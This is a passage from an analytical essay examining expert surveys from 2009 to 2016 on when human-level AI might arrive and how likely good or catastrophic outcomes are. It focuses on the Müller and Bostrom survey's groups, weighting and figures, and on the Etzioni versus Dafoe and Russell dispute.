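The 85% therefore does not imply a 15% chance of disaster. Even if all 60 respondents used the more-likely-than-not reading, those who answered "True" could have put the chance of a bad outcome anywhere from zero to just under 50%, and those who answered "False" anywhere from just over 50% to 100%. The mean probability of a bad outcome could then be anywhere from about 7.5% to 57.5%. The chance of an existential catastrophe could be lower still, since a person might answer "False" because they expected mass unemployment or a more unequal society.

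Some of the "False" answers may have come from people who doubted that AGI would ever exist, rather than from pessimists about its effects. Slightly more than a tenth of the respondents expected AGI only after 2100 or never. The statement was that AGI *will be* a net positive event, so someone who thinks it will never exist could reasonably call that false, though another person with the same view might answer as if it did exist. Sandberg and Bostrom avoided much of this problem by asking about the consequences of *creating* the machine, which a sceptic can consider hypothetically.

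The two questions came with a comment form. According to Mills, many participants used it to object to the survey's structure, suggesting that Barrat and Goertzel could have offered more or different options.

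## The four-group survey of 2012–2013

In 2012 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom reused the five-option question that Bostrom had asked at the Winter Intelligence conference. They asked two groups of conference attendees, as the earlier surveys had done, and then two groups of AI researchers found by other means. This let readers compare people who attended meetings about AGI or the philosophy of AI with people who simply worked in the field.

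### The four groups

The PT-AI group was the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Müller and Bostrom wrote to them in November 2012. They describe the group as mostly theorists, often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of the field's ambitions, was a keynote speaker. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the speakers were a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others, such as cognitive scientists. About 15 of the 88 participants had come for a workshop on the web and philosophy, and a number of them did not answer the survey.

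The AGI group consisted of the 111 people who attended two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012. These were AGI-12, part of the AGI conference series, and AGI Impacts, which covered the risks and effects of AGI. Seven of the 111 came only for AGI Impacts. Müller and Bostrom hosted AGI-12 and organised AGI Impacts. They announced the survey at the meeting and sent it about ten days later.

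In April 2013 the survey went to the Greek AI association, EETN, which had about 250 members and accepted only published AI researchers. The TOP100 group followed in May. It consisted of the 100 living AI authors with the most citations in a Microsoft database, who were mostly technical researchers and older than the average academic.

Everyone in the PT-AI, AGI and TOP100 groups received an email with a personal link to a one-page online form. Those who had not responded got a reminder after ten days and a final one after twenty. The form worked only through these links, so outsiders were very unlikely to get in. Müller and Bostrom could not obtain individual addresses for EETN, so they sent the request and reminders to its mailing list and could not tell which members had answered.

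People who belonged to more than one group received only one invitation, but their answers counted in each group. If someone who had attended both the Thessaloniki and Oxford conferences gave catastrophe a 60% chance, that answer would have raised both groups' means and counted twice in the total. Müller and Bostrom could not use the links to identify overlaps with EETN, so a Greek researcher who had been in Thessaloniki might have received both requests. They thought people were unlikely to fill in the same questionnaire twice, however.

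Of the 88 PT-AI participants, 43 answered (49%), as did 72 of the 111 AGI participants (65%), 26 of the 250 EETN members (10%) and 29 of the TOP100 authors (29%). That makes 170 of 549, or 31%. This response rate happens to equal the probability the respondents gave to a bad outcome, and the two are easy to confuse. (AI Impacts' page on the poll gives PT-AI's response rate as 43%, apparently by mistaking the number of answers for a percentage.)

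Müller and Bostrom thought response rates differed partly because some groups were more familiar with them. They had run the conferences that the PT-AI and AGI participants attended, and they assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them.

### Four questions and a new term

Müller and Bostrom began the questionnaire by defining a "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because they expected familiar ones to put some people off. They found "human-level intelligence" elusive and thought it would meet resistance, while "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence" might have associated the survey with a particular camp. Their definition avoided arguments about what intelligence is by referring only to what a machine can do.

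The precaution had limited effect. The form was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and the invitation named Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Even a recipient who knew nothing about the two researchers could guess that at least one of them was thinking about dangers.

Müller and Bostrom kept the form to four main questions to encourage people to answer. In the first, respondents ticked the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, from a list of 17 options that included neural networks and robotics. Müller and Bostrom included this question partly to make people think about what HLMI would require before they put a date on it. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%, and 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". The groups gave similar answers except on whole brain emulation, which 46%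 of the AGI group chose and nobody in TOP100 did. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favoured and their predictions.

Respondents then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist, assuming science continued without major disruption. They could also tick "never". The overall medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% level and 28 for the 90% level.

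For the third question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the probability that superintelligence would follow within two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

The outcome question came last. It began with the same assumption and continued, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents gave each of the five options a probability in whole percentages.

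The question was about the impact of HLMI if it came to exist, so respondents who thought HLMI impossible were supposed to set that opinion aside. Tom Ziemke, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* on the conference website, thought it odd to make "non-believers" assume that the machine would exist, and expected this to make the answers hard to interpret. J. Mark Bishop wrote there that doubts like his forced a respondent to answer "never" to the timing question and zero to the superintelligence question. It is unclear what such a respondent would enter in the outcome boxes.

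### What each group answered

The figures below are mean probabilities in per cent. The PT-AI row adds up to 99 and the AGI row to 101 because of rounding.

| Group (responses) | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (43) | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI (72) | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| EETN (26) | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
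| TOP100 (29) | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All (170) | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Müller and Bostrom added the last two figures in the "All" row, 13% and 18%, and concluded that "the probability is 31%" that the development turns out bad or extremely bad. They rounded this to "about one in three" in their abstract. The same sum is 35% for PT-AI, 36% for AGI, 19% for EETN and 21% for TOP100. "One in three" fairly summarizes the two conference groups, but the other two were closer to one in five.

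Every group gave more probability to the two good outcomes than to the two bad ones. Even the AGI group, which gave catastrophe a higher probability than any other group did, assigned 53% to good outcomes and 36% to bad ones. This fits with the AGI-11 poll, in which about 85% of respondents called AGI a net positive.

The AGI answers also resemble those from the Winter Intelligence poll. The AGI group put 52% on the two extreme outcomes combined and only 12% on a neutral one. The TOP100 authors put 28% on the extremes and 40% on "on balance good", by far their most favoured outcome.

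Müller and Bostrom pointed out a "notable difference" between PT-AI and AGI, which they called the theoretical groups, and EETN and TOP100, which they called the technical ones. Weighted by the number of responses, the theoretical groups gave existential catastrophe a mean of about 22% and the technical groups about 7%. On the other outcomes the two pairs were often close:

| Outcome | Theoretical groups | Technical groups | Difference in points |
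|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24 | 25 | −1 |
| On balance good | 25 | 35 | −11 |
| More or less neutral | 16 | 19 | −3 |
| On balance bad | 14 | 13 | +1 |
| Extremely bad | 22 | 7 | +15 |

(The differences come from the unrounded figures.) The technical and theoretical groups gave about the same probability to a moderately bad outcome, and also to an extremely good one. They disagreed almost entirely about existential catastrophe. The technical groups thought it less likely, and assigned most of the difference to "on balance good".

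The label "theoretical" suits PT-AI but not AGI. Müller and Bostrom write that the vast majority of AGI participants did technical work. Of all 170 responses, 107 gave computer science as the home discipline and only 20 gave philosophy. At most 55 of those 107 could have come from the technical groups, so at least 52 of the 115 responses in the theoretical groups came from computer scientists. A later blog post, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, contrasts figures of around 20% from philosophy of AI "or other very speculative fields" with around 7% from normal technical research. Those figures are about right, but readers could easily conclude that only philosophers were worried, when the highest figure came from a group made up mostly of people who did technical work.

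### How the total depends on the AGI group

To pool the groups, one multiplies each group's mean by its number of responses, adds up the results and divides by 170:

| Group | Responses | Share of responses | Mean for "extremely bad" | Responses × mean | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 25% | 18 | 774 | 27% |
| AGI | 72 | 42% | 24 | 1,728 | 60% |
| EETN | 26 | 15% | 6 | 156 | 5% |
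| TOP100 | 29 | 17% | 8 | 232 | 8% |
| All | 170 | 100% | 17.0 | 2,890 | 100% |

The AGI participants supplied 42% of the responses, and Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) also noted their dominance in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They accounted for about 60% of the total probability that respondents assigned to existential catastrophe, because they were both the largest group and the most worried.

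The result is 17.0%, a point lower than the 18% that Müller and Bostrom printed. Rounding is unlikely to be the reason, because the pooled figure would only just have reached 17.5% even if every group's true mean had been almost half a point higher than the printed one. Missing answers could explain it. Most of the percentages for the research approaches fit a total of 169 (81 out of 169 is 47.9%, but no whole number out of 170 gives that figure), so at least one person seems to have skipped that question. If nine people in the technical groups had skipped the outcome question, the mean of the remaining answers would be 17.6%, which rounds to 18%. A slip is also possible. The same calculation gives 13.6% for "on balance bad", where the paper has 13%, so it looks as if a point was moved from one outcome to the other. The two bad outcomes total 31% either way.

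A one-point difference matters little compared with the choice of weights. If each group counts equally, the mean for existential catastrophe is (18 + 24 + 6 + 8) ÷ 4 = 14%. If groups are weighted by the number of people invited, EETN's 250 members count more than twice as much as the 111 AGI participants, and the mean falls to about 12%. Weighting by invitations assumes that people who did not answer would have given similar answers to those in their group who did, which is a large assumption when nine out of ten EETN members did not answer.

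None of these weightings is the correct one, because the four groups together do not represent any population. The AGI group made up 42% of respondents, but it should count for very little in an estimate of opinion in AI as a whole, since few AI researchers worked on AGI at the time. If AGI researchers made up 5% of the field and everyone else thought like the two technical groups, the mean would be about 8%. Someone who believes only people who study general intelligence have a useful opinion could equally well ignore the technical groups and use the AGI group's 24%. The 18% lies between these figures mainly because so many AGI participants answered.

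Pooling affected the dates as well. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 in the AGI group and 2040 overall, but 2048 in PT-AI and 2050 in both EETN and TOP100. AI Impacts' page on the poll gives 2040 for TOP100, but all three TOP100 dates on that page match those for the combined sample, so they were probably copied from the wrong row.

### Possible reasons for the gap

The small numbers alone are unlikely to have produced the gap between the theoretical and technical groups. Müller and Bostrom printed standard deviations for the timing answers but not for the outcome question. Still, the answers had to lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how much they could vary. If a group's mean is m, its standard deviation can be no larger than √(m × (100 − m)), and it is that large only if everyone answers either 0% or 100%. This gives at most 41 points for the theoretical groups and 26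 for the technical ones. The standard error of the difference between their means is then at most

√(41² ÷ 115 + 26² ÷ 55) ≈ 5.2 points.

The actual difference was 14.7 points, nearly three times as much. This calculation treats the respondents as random samples, which they were not, so it does not measure bias. It also ignores the few people who were counted twice. The smaller differences within each pair could easily be due to chance. If answers typically varied by 25 points, the six-point difference between AGI and PT-AI would be only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.8 points.

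Seniority is not a convincing explanation either. The TOP100 authors were older and more eminent than most academics, but EETN members only needed to have published research in AI, and their figure for catastrophe was slightly lower than the TOP100's.

One possibility is that the theoretical groups knew the arguments for danger better. The AGI participants had just spent several days at a meeting with a companion conference on AGI's risks. A researcher who had never considered how a machine might come to work against people would have had little reason to assign much probability to the last option. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of AI experts, offers some support, since its least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the link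 could run in either direction. Hearing about the danger does not always persuade people, either. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist, evidently knew about the worry but rejected it, commenting on Müller and Bostrom's form that sales of books and films largely drove the present fear of AI.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to rate their own expertise on the survey's questions from 0 to 9, but did not ask what they had read or heard. The average rating was 5.85, which they did not break down by group.

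The groups may also have differed in how powerful they expected AI to become. A machine that does most jobs about as well as a typical person is less obviously a threat to humanity's survival than one that greatly surpasses everyone. The third question allows a rough check of this explanation. The table lists the median probabilities of superintelligence that Müller and Bostrom reported for each group beside the group's means for the outcome question.

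| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Extremely bad (mean) | Both extremes together (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 24% | 52% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 6% | 37% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 8% | 28% |

The AGI group fits the explanation well. Its members were by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow HLMI, and they gave the most total probability to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. PT-AI does not fit, because its mean probability for catastrophe was three times EETN's even though the two groups' medians for superintelligence following HLMI were close, at 60% and 55%. PT-AI's expected dates for HLMI were also close to those of the technical groups.

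A crude calculation also suggests that the groups disagreed about how dangerous a superintelligence would be, as well as about whether one would appear. Suppose that only superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, and that it would arrive within 30 years of HLMI or not at all. Dividing each group's figure for catastrophe by its figure for superintelligence then gives a rough chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives: 30% for PT-AI, 27% for AGI, 11% for EETN and 16% for TOP100. The ratios for the two theoretical groups, PT-AI and AGI, are nearly equal, so their different expectations about superintelligence could account for the whole difference between their catastrophe figures. The technical groups' ratios are much lower. If the TOP100 group had been as confident of superintelligence as the AGI group but had kept its own 16%, its figure for catastrophe would have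 risen from 8% to about 14%, still ten points below the AGI group's 24%. These ratios are only a rough guide because they mix means with medians.

PT-AI's high figure seems to have a different explanation from that of the AGI participants, who had both great hopes and great fears. Of all the groups, PT-AI members gave the lowest probability to an extremely good outcome and the highest to a moderately bad one, which looks more like general wariness about AI than a belief that the stakes were enormous. They also gave the highest probability to a neutral outcome, perhaps because some of them doubted that HLMI was possible and had no firm view of what it would do.

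People's opinions about AGI may have affected whether they attended. Researchers who think that AGI is a fantasy, or that its effects will be unremarkable, have little reason to travel to a conference about it. Those who do attend probably include both people who hope for a great deal and people who fear the worst. AI Impacts thinks conferences on the impacts of AGI are likely to attract people who think the subject already deserves attention. The seven people who came only for AGI Impacts were probably too few to account for the AGI group's result. Even if all seven had answered and put the probability of catastrophe at 60%, the other 65 would have averaged about 20%. Some of those 65 may also have attended both conferences because the risks concerned them.

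There is evidence of such sorting for forecasts of timing. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream AI conferences and at a joint event in Prague that included that year's AGI conference, and obtained 164 complete responses. Which conference people attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast, after controlling for job, region and gender. People at the Prague event expected powerful AI sooner and were less uncertain about it. Because attendees were chosen at random, the difference is hard to attribute to enthusiasts volunteering, although people could still decline. The survey had no question about outcomes, so it supports the idea that AGI conferences attract people with distinctive views but doesn't establish that they attract fearful people.

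*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, compares public predictions made since 2000. The median prediction for human-level AI was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. AI Impacts notes that a gap like this can mean either that some groups have better information or that the groups have different biases. Similarly, the AGI participants may have thought harder about a catastrophic danger that their colleagues overlooked, or they may have attended because they already took it seriously, which would not make them wrong. It is hard to tell afterwards whether people formed their views through working in a field or entered it because of them.

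Respondents' relationships with the researchers may also have influenced their answers. The PT-AI and AGI participants had attended Müller and Bostrom's conferences, and one of the two researchers was writing a book on superintelligence. Some participants might have taken the idea of catastrophe more seriously out of courtesy. The form promised anonymity in any published results, but personal survey links let Müller and Bostrom see who had responded. The technical groups had less reason to please them. But Dreyfus also knew them, and he refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased.

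Individual answers would help to choose between some of these explanations. If TOP100 authors who were confident of superintelligence were about as worried as equally confident AGI participants, then expectations about AI's power would explain much of the gap. Individual answers would also make it possible to compare the computer scientists in the AGI group with those in EETN, and would show whether a few very high answers produced PT-AI's 18%. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the anonymised raw data on a website for this sort of use. In *Questionnaire*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) opened the form to the general public in July 2014 and directed readers to the same site for the expert and public results. By November 2026 the results page on the PT-AI conference website had only a heading and a reference to the paper, so readers could not use it to check the printed means or find out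 why the total is 18% and not 17%.

The respondents' comments were still online, but without each person's group or the probabilities they had given. Even with the complete answers, researchers could not separate the effect of exposure from that of attendance, because nobody asked the respondents what they had thought about catastrophe before they first went to an AGI conference, or why they went.

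## The most-cited AI authors and the 2016 dispute over their answers

The TOP100 group consisted of the authors other researchers had cited most, rather than people who had chosen to attend a conference. Some later writers relied on this group alone for that reason. In 2016, its answers became part of a public argument about whether AI experts considered superintelligence a threat.

### How Müller and Bostrom made the list

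In May 2013 Müller and Bostrom took a ranking of artificial intelligence authors by citations across all years from Microsoft Academic Search, an online index of scholarly papers. They removed the authors who had died and moved down the list until they had 100 living people. They then searched the web for professional email addresses.

Müller and Bostrom told recipients that they were writing to them because of their prominence. They said they wanted to know how the 100 most-cited people in AI viewed progress toward the field's original goal of intelligent machines, and what impacts those people would expect. They warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, and asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Only 29 of the 100 responded, far fewer than Müller and Bostrom had said they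 needed.

A ranking by total citations favours long careers. A researcher cited 300 times a year for 30 years has 9,000 citations and outranks one cited 1,000 times a year for five years, who has 5,000. Müller and Bostrom also note that many of the authors were from the United States.

Total citations also lag behind changes of direction in a field. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2016) recalls that most AI researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the technique behind many recent advances, until the few who persisted began to get impressive results. Researchers whose approach had only just started to work by 2013 might not have had time to climb the ranking.

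The authors on the list were also old enough to remember earlier promises about AI that were not met. Conitzer writes that the field lost funding and respect more than once after such failures, and that its researchers learned to avoid anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype. This caution could have made the TOP100 authors sceptical of early dates for HLMI and of talk about catastrophe.

Citations don't measure how much someone has thought about the long-run effects of AI. A person could be on the list for work on planning or logic without having considered the subject before the email arrived. But for the same reason, the ranking didn't favour enthusiasts or pessimists about AGI, as a conference on AGI might.

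### Muehlhauser's reasons for using this group alone

In his 2016 review of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser wrote that most surveys had at least one of three faults: most respondents were not AI scientists, respondents were mainly people who worked on human-level AI or were enthusiastic about it, or the researchers had not used an objective criterion to choose whom to ask. His examples of the third fault were surveys of people who attended the AI@50 conference and people whom the economist Robin Hanson "happened to ask". The Winter Intelligence poll would have the first fault, and the two AGI conference polls would have the second. Muehlhauser judged that only the TOP100 survey avoided all three.

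The word "only" is open to question, because membership of the Greek AI association is as definite a criterion as a place in a citation ranking. The TOP100 group is still the better choice, since the association's members came from one country and few of them answered. But the two groups gave similar figures for existential catastrophe.

Muehlhauser was reviewing forecasts of timing and did not discuss the outcome question. His three criteria concern whom the researchers asked, but a well-chosen list can still produce a misleading result if most of the people on it don't reply. He evidently saw this as a weakness, because he wanted someone to repeat the survey every three to five years, try hard to raise the response rate, and perhaps extend the list to 300 authors.

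He had already used the group's answers to the outcome question in a 2014 article for the World Economic Forum, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He reported that AI scientists were divided over the impact of HLMI, that "on balance good" had the highest average probability, at 40%, and that existential catastrophe had "just 8%". He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the article argued that AI was an eventual existential threat worth addressing. The pooled 18% would have supported that argument better, so he deserves credit for using the lower figure. But he left out the 13% for "on balance bad", so readers could not tell that the group had given bad outcomes about a one-in-five chance overall.

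### Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows

Early in 2016, Bostrom spoke at a major AI conference in Phoenix. Conitzer, who attended, saw researchers complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. In a panel afterward, Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got supportive laughs by pointing out that Bostrom's talk had contained no data. He quickly acknowledged that the lack of data was inherent in the problem.

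That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* notes that AAAI elects fellows for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years, so they were probably similar to the TOP100 authors in seniority. The survey's one question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

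| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

MIT Technology Review published the results that September in Etzioni's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He argued that assessing a risk is a statistical exercise that depends on data, while Bostrom's book offered over 300 pages of mostly philosophical argument. The book's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from the 2012–2013 survey. Etzioni objected that Bostrom did not give the response rates or the wording of the questions, or account for his reliance on data collected in Greece. He surveyed the AAAI fellows to get a more accurate picture of leading researchers' views. He admitted that surveys have limited scientific value and are very sensitive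 to wording and the choice of respondents, but noted that Bostrom had used one too.

Etzioni was right that the pooled sample was a poor guide to the opinion of leading researchers, since most of the respondents had attended either an AGI conference or one on the philosophy of AI. His more specific complaints were weaker. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives the response rate of each group and the exact questions. He named the attendees of the Thessaloniki conference and the members of the Greek association, but not the TOP100 authors, who had the most in common with his own respondents. Leaving out both of the groups he named would have raised the mean for existential catastrophe, recalculated from the group averages, from about 17% to about 19%.

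The article's conclusion was about when superintelligence would arrive, though a reader who saw only the headline would have thought Etzioni had asked the fellows about danger. He counted everyone who had answered "more than 25 years" or "never" and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also included the potential risk of superintelligence among the "valid concerns" about AI.

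### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

Two academics replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*: Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. They objected mainly that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity. Dafoe also collaborated that year on a survey of machine learning researchers, which AI Impacts describes in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

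Russell was one of the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years", and he considered AI an existential risk. Bostrom also thought late arrival was more likely than the dates in his own survey implied. A respondent could therefore expect superintelligence to take a long time and still fear it. If the 20 fellows who answered "never" saw no danger from superintelligence, anywhere from one (Russell) to 60 respondents could have considered it a threat.

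Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni's results were entirely consistent with those Bostrom had used. They were largely right. The TOP100 authors' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, 34 years after Etzioni's survey, and superintelligence would presumably take longer. Anyone who held that view would have answered "more than 25 years".

The medians in the 2012–2013 survey also suggest how much Etzioni's question left out. The TOP100 authors' median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024. A fellow who put a 10% chance on superintelligence by 2026 and a 60% chance on a date after 2041 would still have answered "more than 25 years", because the fellows apparently had to choose one of the four periods. The zero in the first row of the table therefore means that no fellow thought the next ten years was the best answer, though some may have considered arrival that soon a real possibility.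 "More than 25 years" also covered both 2045 and 3000. One fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

The 25% who answered "never" are harder to compare with the earlier survey. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box only for HLMI, and no more than 16.5% of their respondents ticked it at any level. Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone, so a higher share is unsurprising. It is still new information that a substantial minority of the fellows who replied rejected the possibility outright. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI "inevitable". This overstates the answers too, because a person can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable.

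Etzioni later blurred the difference between human-level AI and superintelligence. In an interview, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he cited the survey to support his view that human-level AI was at least 25 years away, and said that he had asked the fellows about a system "as smart as people are in the broad sense". But the question had specified something much smarter than the best human brains. A fellow might have expected human-level AI in 20 years and superintelligence in 40, so the survey does not support Etzioni's claim about human-level AI.

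### How many of the 29 expected harm

Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the TOP100 respondents had given the two bad outcomes, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad", a combined chance of at least 15%. They cited this as evidence that leading researchers did see a threat. It is the most useful published fact about the individual answers, because Müller and Bostrom give only the group's means in their paper.

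Those means were 13% and 8%, or 21% for the two outcomes together. Very different sets of answers could produce about the same total, as these invented examples show:

| Answers for the two bad outcomes combined | Mean | Respondents at 15% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 6 people answer 100%, 23 answer 0% | 21% | 6 of 29 |
| 15 people answer 40%, 14 answer 0% | 21% | 15 of 29 |
| 29 people answer 21% | 21% | 29 of 29 |

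Dafoe and Russell's count rules out the first pattern, in which a few extreme pessimists produce the whole average. It also means the median was at least 15%, not far below the mean. The count fits either of the other two patterns, so it remains unclear whether nearly everyone was somewhat worried or about half the respondents were worried and the rest were not.

The count does not show that more than half of the respondents saw a substantial chance of an existential catastrophe. Fifteen people could each have given 15% to "on balance bad" and 0% to "extremely bad". The mean of 8% for "extremely bad" could have come from three people answering about 77% each and the other 26 answering 0%, or from all 29 answering 8%. Dafoe and Russell described the outcomes accurately, but they cited the figure in response to a headline about a threat to humanity, and an outcome can be bad on balance without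 threatening humanity.

Dafoe and Russell also wrote that Bostrom had surveyed "the top 100 most cited AI researchers" and did not mention in the article that only 29 had answered. A reader could easily take "more than half" to mean more than 50 eminent researchers, when it might have meant only 15. Etzioni had more respondents and a higher response rate. What the other 71 authors thought is a separate problem. The word "substantial" and the 15% threshold were also Dafoe and Russell's choices. The count would have been at least as high at 10%, and might have been well under half at 25%.

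Checking the figure or trying another threshold would require the individual answers. Muehlhauser's 2016 list of sources included an archived copy of the data file.

The same answers are also relevant to Etzioni's complaint that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this argument nonsense and compared it to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because nuclear power might provide cheap electricity. But the five-option question had already made respondents weigh the benefits too, and the TOP100 authors gave the two good outcomes 60%.

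### Where the two sides still disagreed

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. His article had quoted an anonymous fellow who called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump. Dafoe and Russell had accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack, and he apologised for using the comparison. He agreed with them that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He repeated that scientists should use data to assess claims about the risk of AI, and said his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He did not address the objection that his data were about timing, or dispute the count of TOP100 answers.

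Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument about whether experts saw a threat, because they had answers to a question about harm, though from only 29 people, and Etzioni had none. Etzioni did show that few of the eminent researchers who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years. That result undercuts anyone who cites expert opinion to claim that superintelligence is imminent, but Bostrom had made no such claim in his book.

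Etzioni's position was closer to theirs than his headline suggested. He told Scientific American that over a thousand years or an indefinite future it was "absolutely" possible that AI could spell doom for the human race, but that this should not distract people from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. In another interview that year, he said malevolent AI was reasonable to consider on a scale of 50 to 100 years or more, but not urgent (Carmichael, 2016, *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*).

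They differed mainly over when to start preparing, which neither survey asked about. Dafoe and Russell argued that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still deserve attention now, as with climate change. They also warned against being confident that a technology is remote. In September 1933 the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Muehlhauser, who expected HLMI later than most AI scientists did, had argued in 2014 that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If superintelligence is 40 years away, safety work that takes 35 years must begin within five, while work that takes ten can wait 30 years, when people will know much more about the machines. Two researchers could therefore agree on the date and the danger but disagree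 about what to do, because they expect the safety work to take different amounts of time.

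## What the questions asked and what the percentages mean

Etzioni's headline presented answers about dates as answers about danger. The four outcome questions from 2009 to 2013 did ask about benefit and harm, but they covered different events and different degrees of harm, and the researchers published different kinds of results.

| Survey | What respondents had to suppose | Outcome | Form of answer | Published result |
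|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | An AGI is the first to pass the Turing test, and one of three named developers made it | "Negative-to-humanity" (probably "strongly" so on the form) | A probability for each developer | 4 of 21 people above 60% for all three developers, and a chart |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, January 2011 | Someone creates "human-level (and beyond human-level)" machine intelligence | "Ultimate consequences", from extremely good to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe" | A probability for each of five boxes | A chart, with no printed averages |
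| Barrat and Goertzel, 2011 | Nothing: the statement is that AGI "will be" a benefit | "A net positive event for humankind" | True or false | About 85% of 60 people chose "True" |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | HLMI exists at some point | Overall impact on humanity in the long run, from extremely good to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | Five probabilities that add up to 100% | A mean for each option, including 18% for the worst |

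### Why the answers do not fit on one scale

On the five-option forms, someone whose views stayed the same across all the questionnaires might give 35% to an extremely good outcome, 25% to "on balance good", 10% to neutral, 15% to "on balance bad" and 15% to "extremely bad", the last option. In the AGI-11 poll, the same person would probably mark "True", since good outcomes are twice as likely as bad ones. In 2009, the answer for a typical developer would have been about 30% if "negative" covers both kinds of bad outcome, and about 15% if it covers only the worst kind.

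The person would also have affected each published result differently. They would not have been among the four pessimists of 2009, would have added to the 85% majority in 2011, and would have pulled the 18% down slightly. Readers could not tell from the results that all three included the same opinion.

"Net positive" also requires a comparison that "extremely bad" does not. Suppose a respondent thinks humanity has a 25% chance of destroying itself without AGI and a 15% chance with it, because AGI would help prevent wars and pandemics but add a new danger. AGI is then a net benefit, despite the remaining 15% chance of catastrophe. Some respondents thought along these lines. In PT-AI's collection of comments on the 2012–2013 form, Stephen Muggleton wrote that the long-term challenges to humanity's existence require all the intelligence people can engineer, and the computer scientist Richard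 Sutton complained that Müller and Bostrom had neglected the "compared to what" problem in their outcome question.

Sutton also objected to the idea of a single "impact on humanity", since people differ in what they consider good and bad. For example, another respondent, David Davenport, thought superior machines would likely replace humanity and called this "probably a good thing", comparable to the step from Neanderthals to modern humans. Someone who shared his forecast but not his values would have classified that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

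Other futures are hard to classify even for people with ordinary values. Bill Hibbard worried mainly that AI would let a small group dominate everyone else, rather than wipe humanity out. Such domination is clearly "negative-to-humanity", but it counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and destroys most of what humanity could have become. One person with Hibbard's worry might therefore have used the fourth box and another the fifth.

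### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens if another does. If there is a 10% chance of rain, and an 80% chance that organisers will cancel a match when it rains, the chance that rain stops the match is only 8%.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", so the 18% is conditional in the same way. To turn it into a plain forecast, a reader has to multiply:

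P(HLMI exists and the outcome is extremely bad) = P(HLMI ever exists) × P(extremely bad if HLMI exists)

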